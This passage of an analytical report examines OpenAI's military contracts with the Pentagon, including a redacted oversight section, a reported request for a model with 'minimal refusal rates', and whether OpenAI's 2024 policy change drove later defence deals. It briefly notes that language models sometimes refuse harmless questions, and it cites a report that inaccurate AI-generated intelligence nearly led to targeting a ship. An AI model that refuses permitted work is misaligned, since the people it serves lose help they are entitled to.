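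OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) could not establish whether this promise was binding, because OpenAI had not released the contract. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, told one critic that she was not obliged to share the contract's text. When the government released a version of the contract in September, it blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight".

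OpenAI's stated limits are stronger than a bare "all lawful purposes" clause but weaker than what Anthropic demanded, which was a ban on both uses even where the law allowed them.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

Another document released in September raised doubts about OpenAI's technical safeguards. It describes a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would refuse as few military requests as possible. The Intercept obtained the document through a freedom of information lawsuit, and Biddle (2026) reported it on 8 September in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

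The request may be less sinister than it looks, since language models sometimes refuse harmless questions, and an army medic may have good reason to ask about blast wounds. But refusals are also one way OpenAI enforces its limits. If a model almost never refused, OpenAI would have to rely more on the contract and the Pentagon's good faith.

OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the words reached the final contract. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, described the document as an earlier draft and said the company had rejected the language. Biddle had reason to doubt this, because the lawsuit had sought only final contracts and none of the released files was labelled a draft. In a separate document dated 6 February, both sides had agreed to an expanded version with the same number, P00003.

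The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

The public record does not settle whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause, but OpenAI has confirmed that the Pentagon asked for it. If OpenAI's account is true, the episode is evidence that the company could still reject a military demand and keep the contract.

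### The companies' case

The companies have good arguments for some of this work. OpenAI runs a cyber defence programme called Daybreak, which it has opened to Ukraine and offered to American utilities. A person could oppose AI targeting and still want Ukraine better protected against hackers. But the Pentagon contracts also cover warfighting, so the arguments for defensive work justify only part of them.

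OpenAI also argues that the US military needs strong models because potential adversaries are adopting AI. China is the obvious example. When OpenAI hired Driscoll, Altman spoke of working with other countries to spread "democratic AI". If companies in democracies refused all military work while China's army adopted AI freely, democratic states could lose an important advantage. That is a strong reason to supply the Pentagon, but a supplier still has to decide which uses to refuse.

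Albergotti thinks the military will probably make that choice, because its people will have to answer for the results. Voters also haven't authorised companies to direct a war. But democratic control requires lawmakers to know what the military has agreed to, and Warren was still asking Hegseth for the contract terms two months after the 1 May deals.

Some employees prefer to influence the military from inside. A person familiar with OpenAI's deliberations told Albergotti that staff wanted to supply ChatGPT to the military partly to deny an advantage to xAI's Grok. Yager offers the best evidence that such influence can work. She brought in international experts to test OpenAI's models with high-stakes military questions, and engineers adjusted the models in response. She has also worked to make the models' answers reflect the laws of war.

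This is an improvement, although an officer still decides what to do with a better answer. Forlini cites a report that the US military nearly targeted a Chinese military ship because of inaccurate AI-generated intelligence.

OpenAI had less success in helping Anthropic. It told the government that it opposed the supply-chain designation and asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms. But OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown, which gave the Pentagon a replacement supplier and weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. Warren cites a report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give way.

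### Did the 2024 deletion cause the later deals?

OpenAI's removal of its military ban was one sign of a wider shift towards defence work among AI companies. It made OpenAI's own defence deals easier, but there is little evidence that it caused the rest of the shift.

The Pentagon was reportedly experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023, before OpenAI removed its military ban. That report, which Gizmodo took from Wired, relied on unnamed sources, but Microsoft confirmed that its service offering the models had become available to the US government that year. Anthropic, whose published rules had not singled out armed forces, got its models onto US classified networks before OpenAI did. Meta and Google changed their rules after OpenAI did, but no public evidence shows that they were copying it.

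The deletion mattered more for OpenAI. A company with a published ban on "military and warfare" would have been embarrassed to sign a contract for "warfighting", and Gizmodo thinks the change "paved the way" for the Pentagon deal. But OpenAI wrote the ban and could have removed it whenever a contract required. The Pentagon's demand for AI and the competition between suppliers better explain what followed. If OpenAI had kept the ban, the Pentagon could still have bought Claude, Gemini and Grok, and it might have continued to use OpenAI's models through Microsoft.
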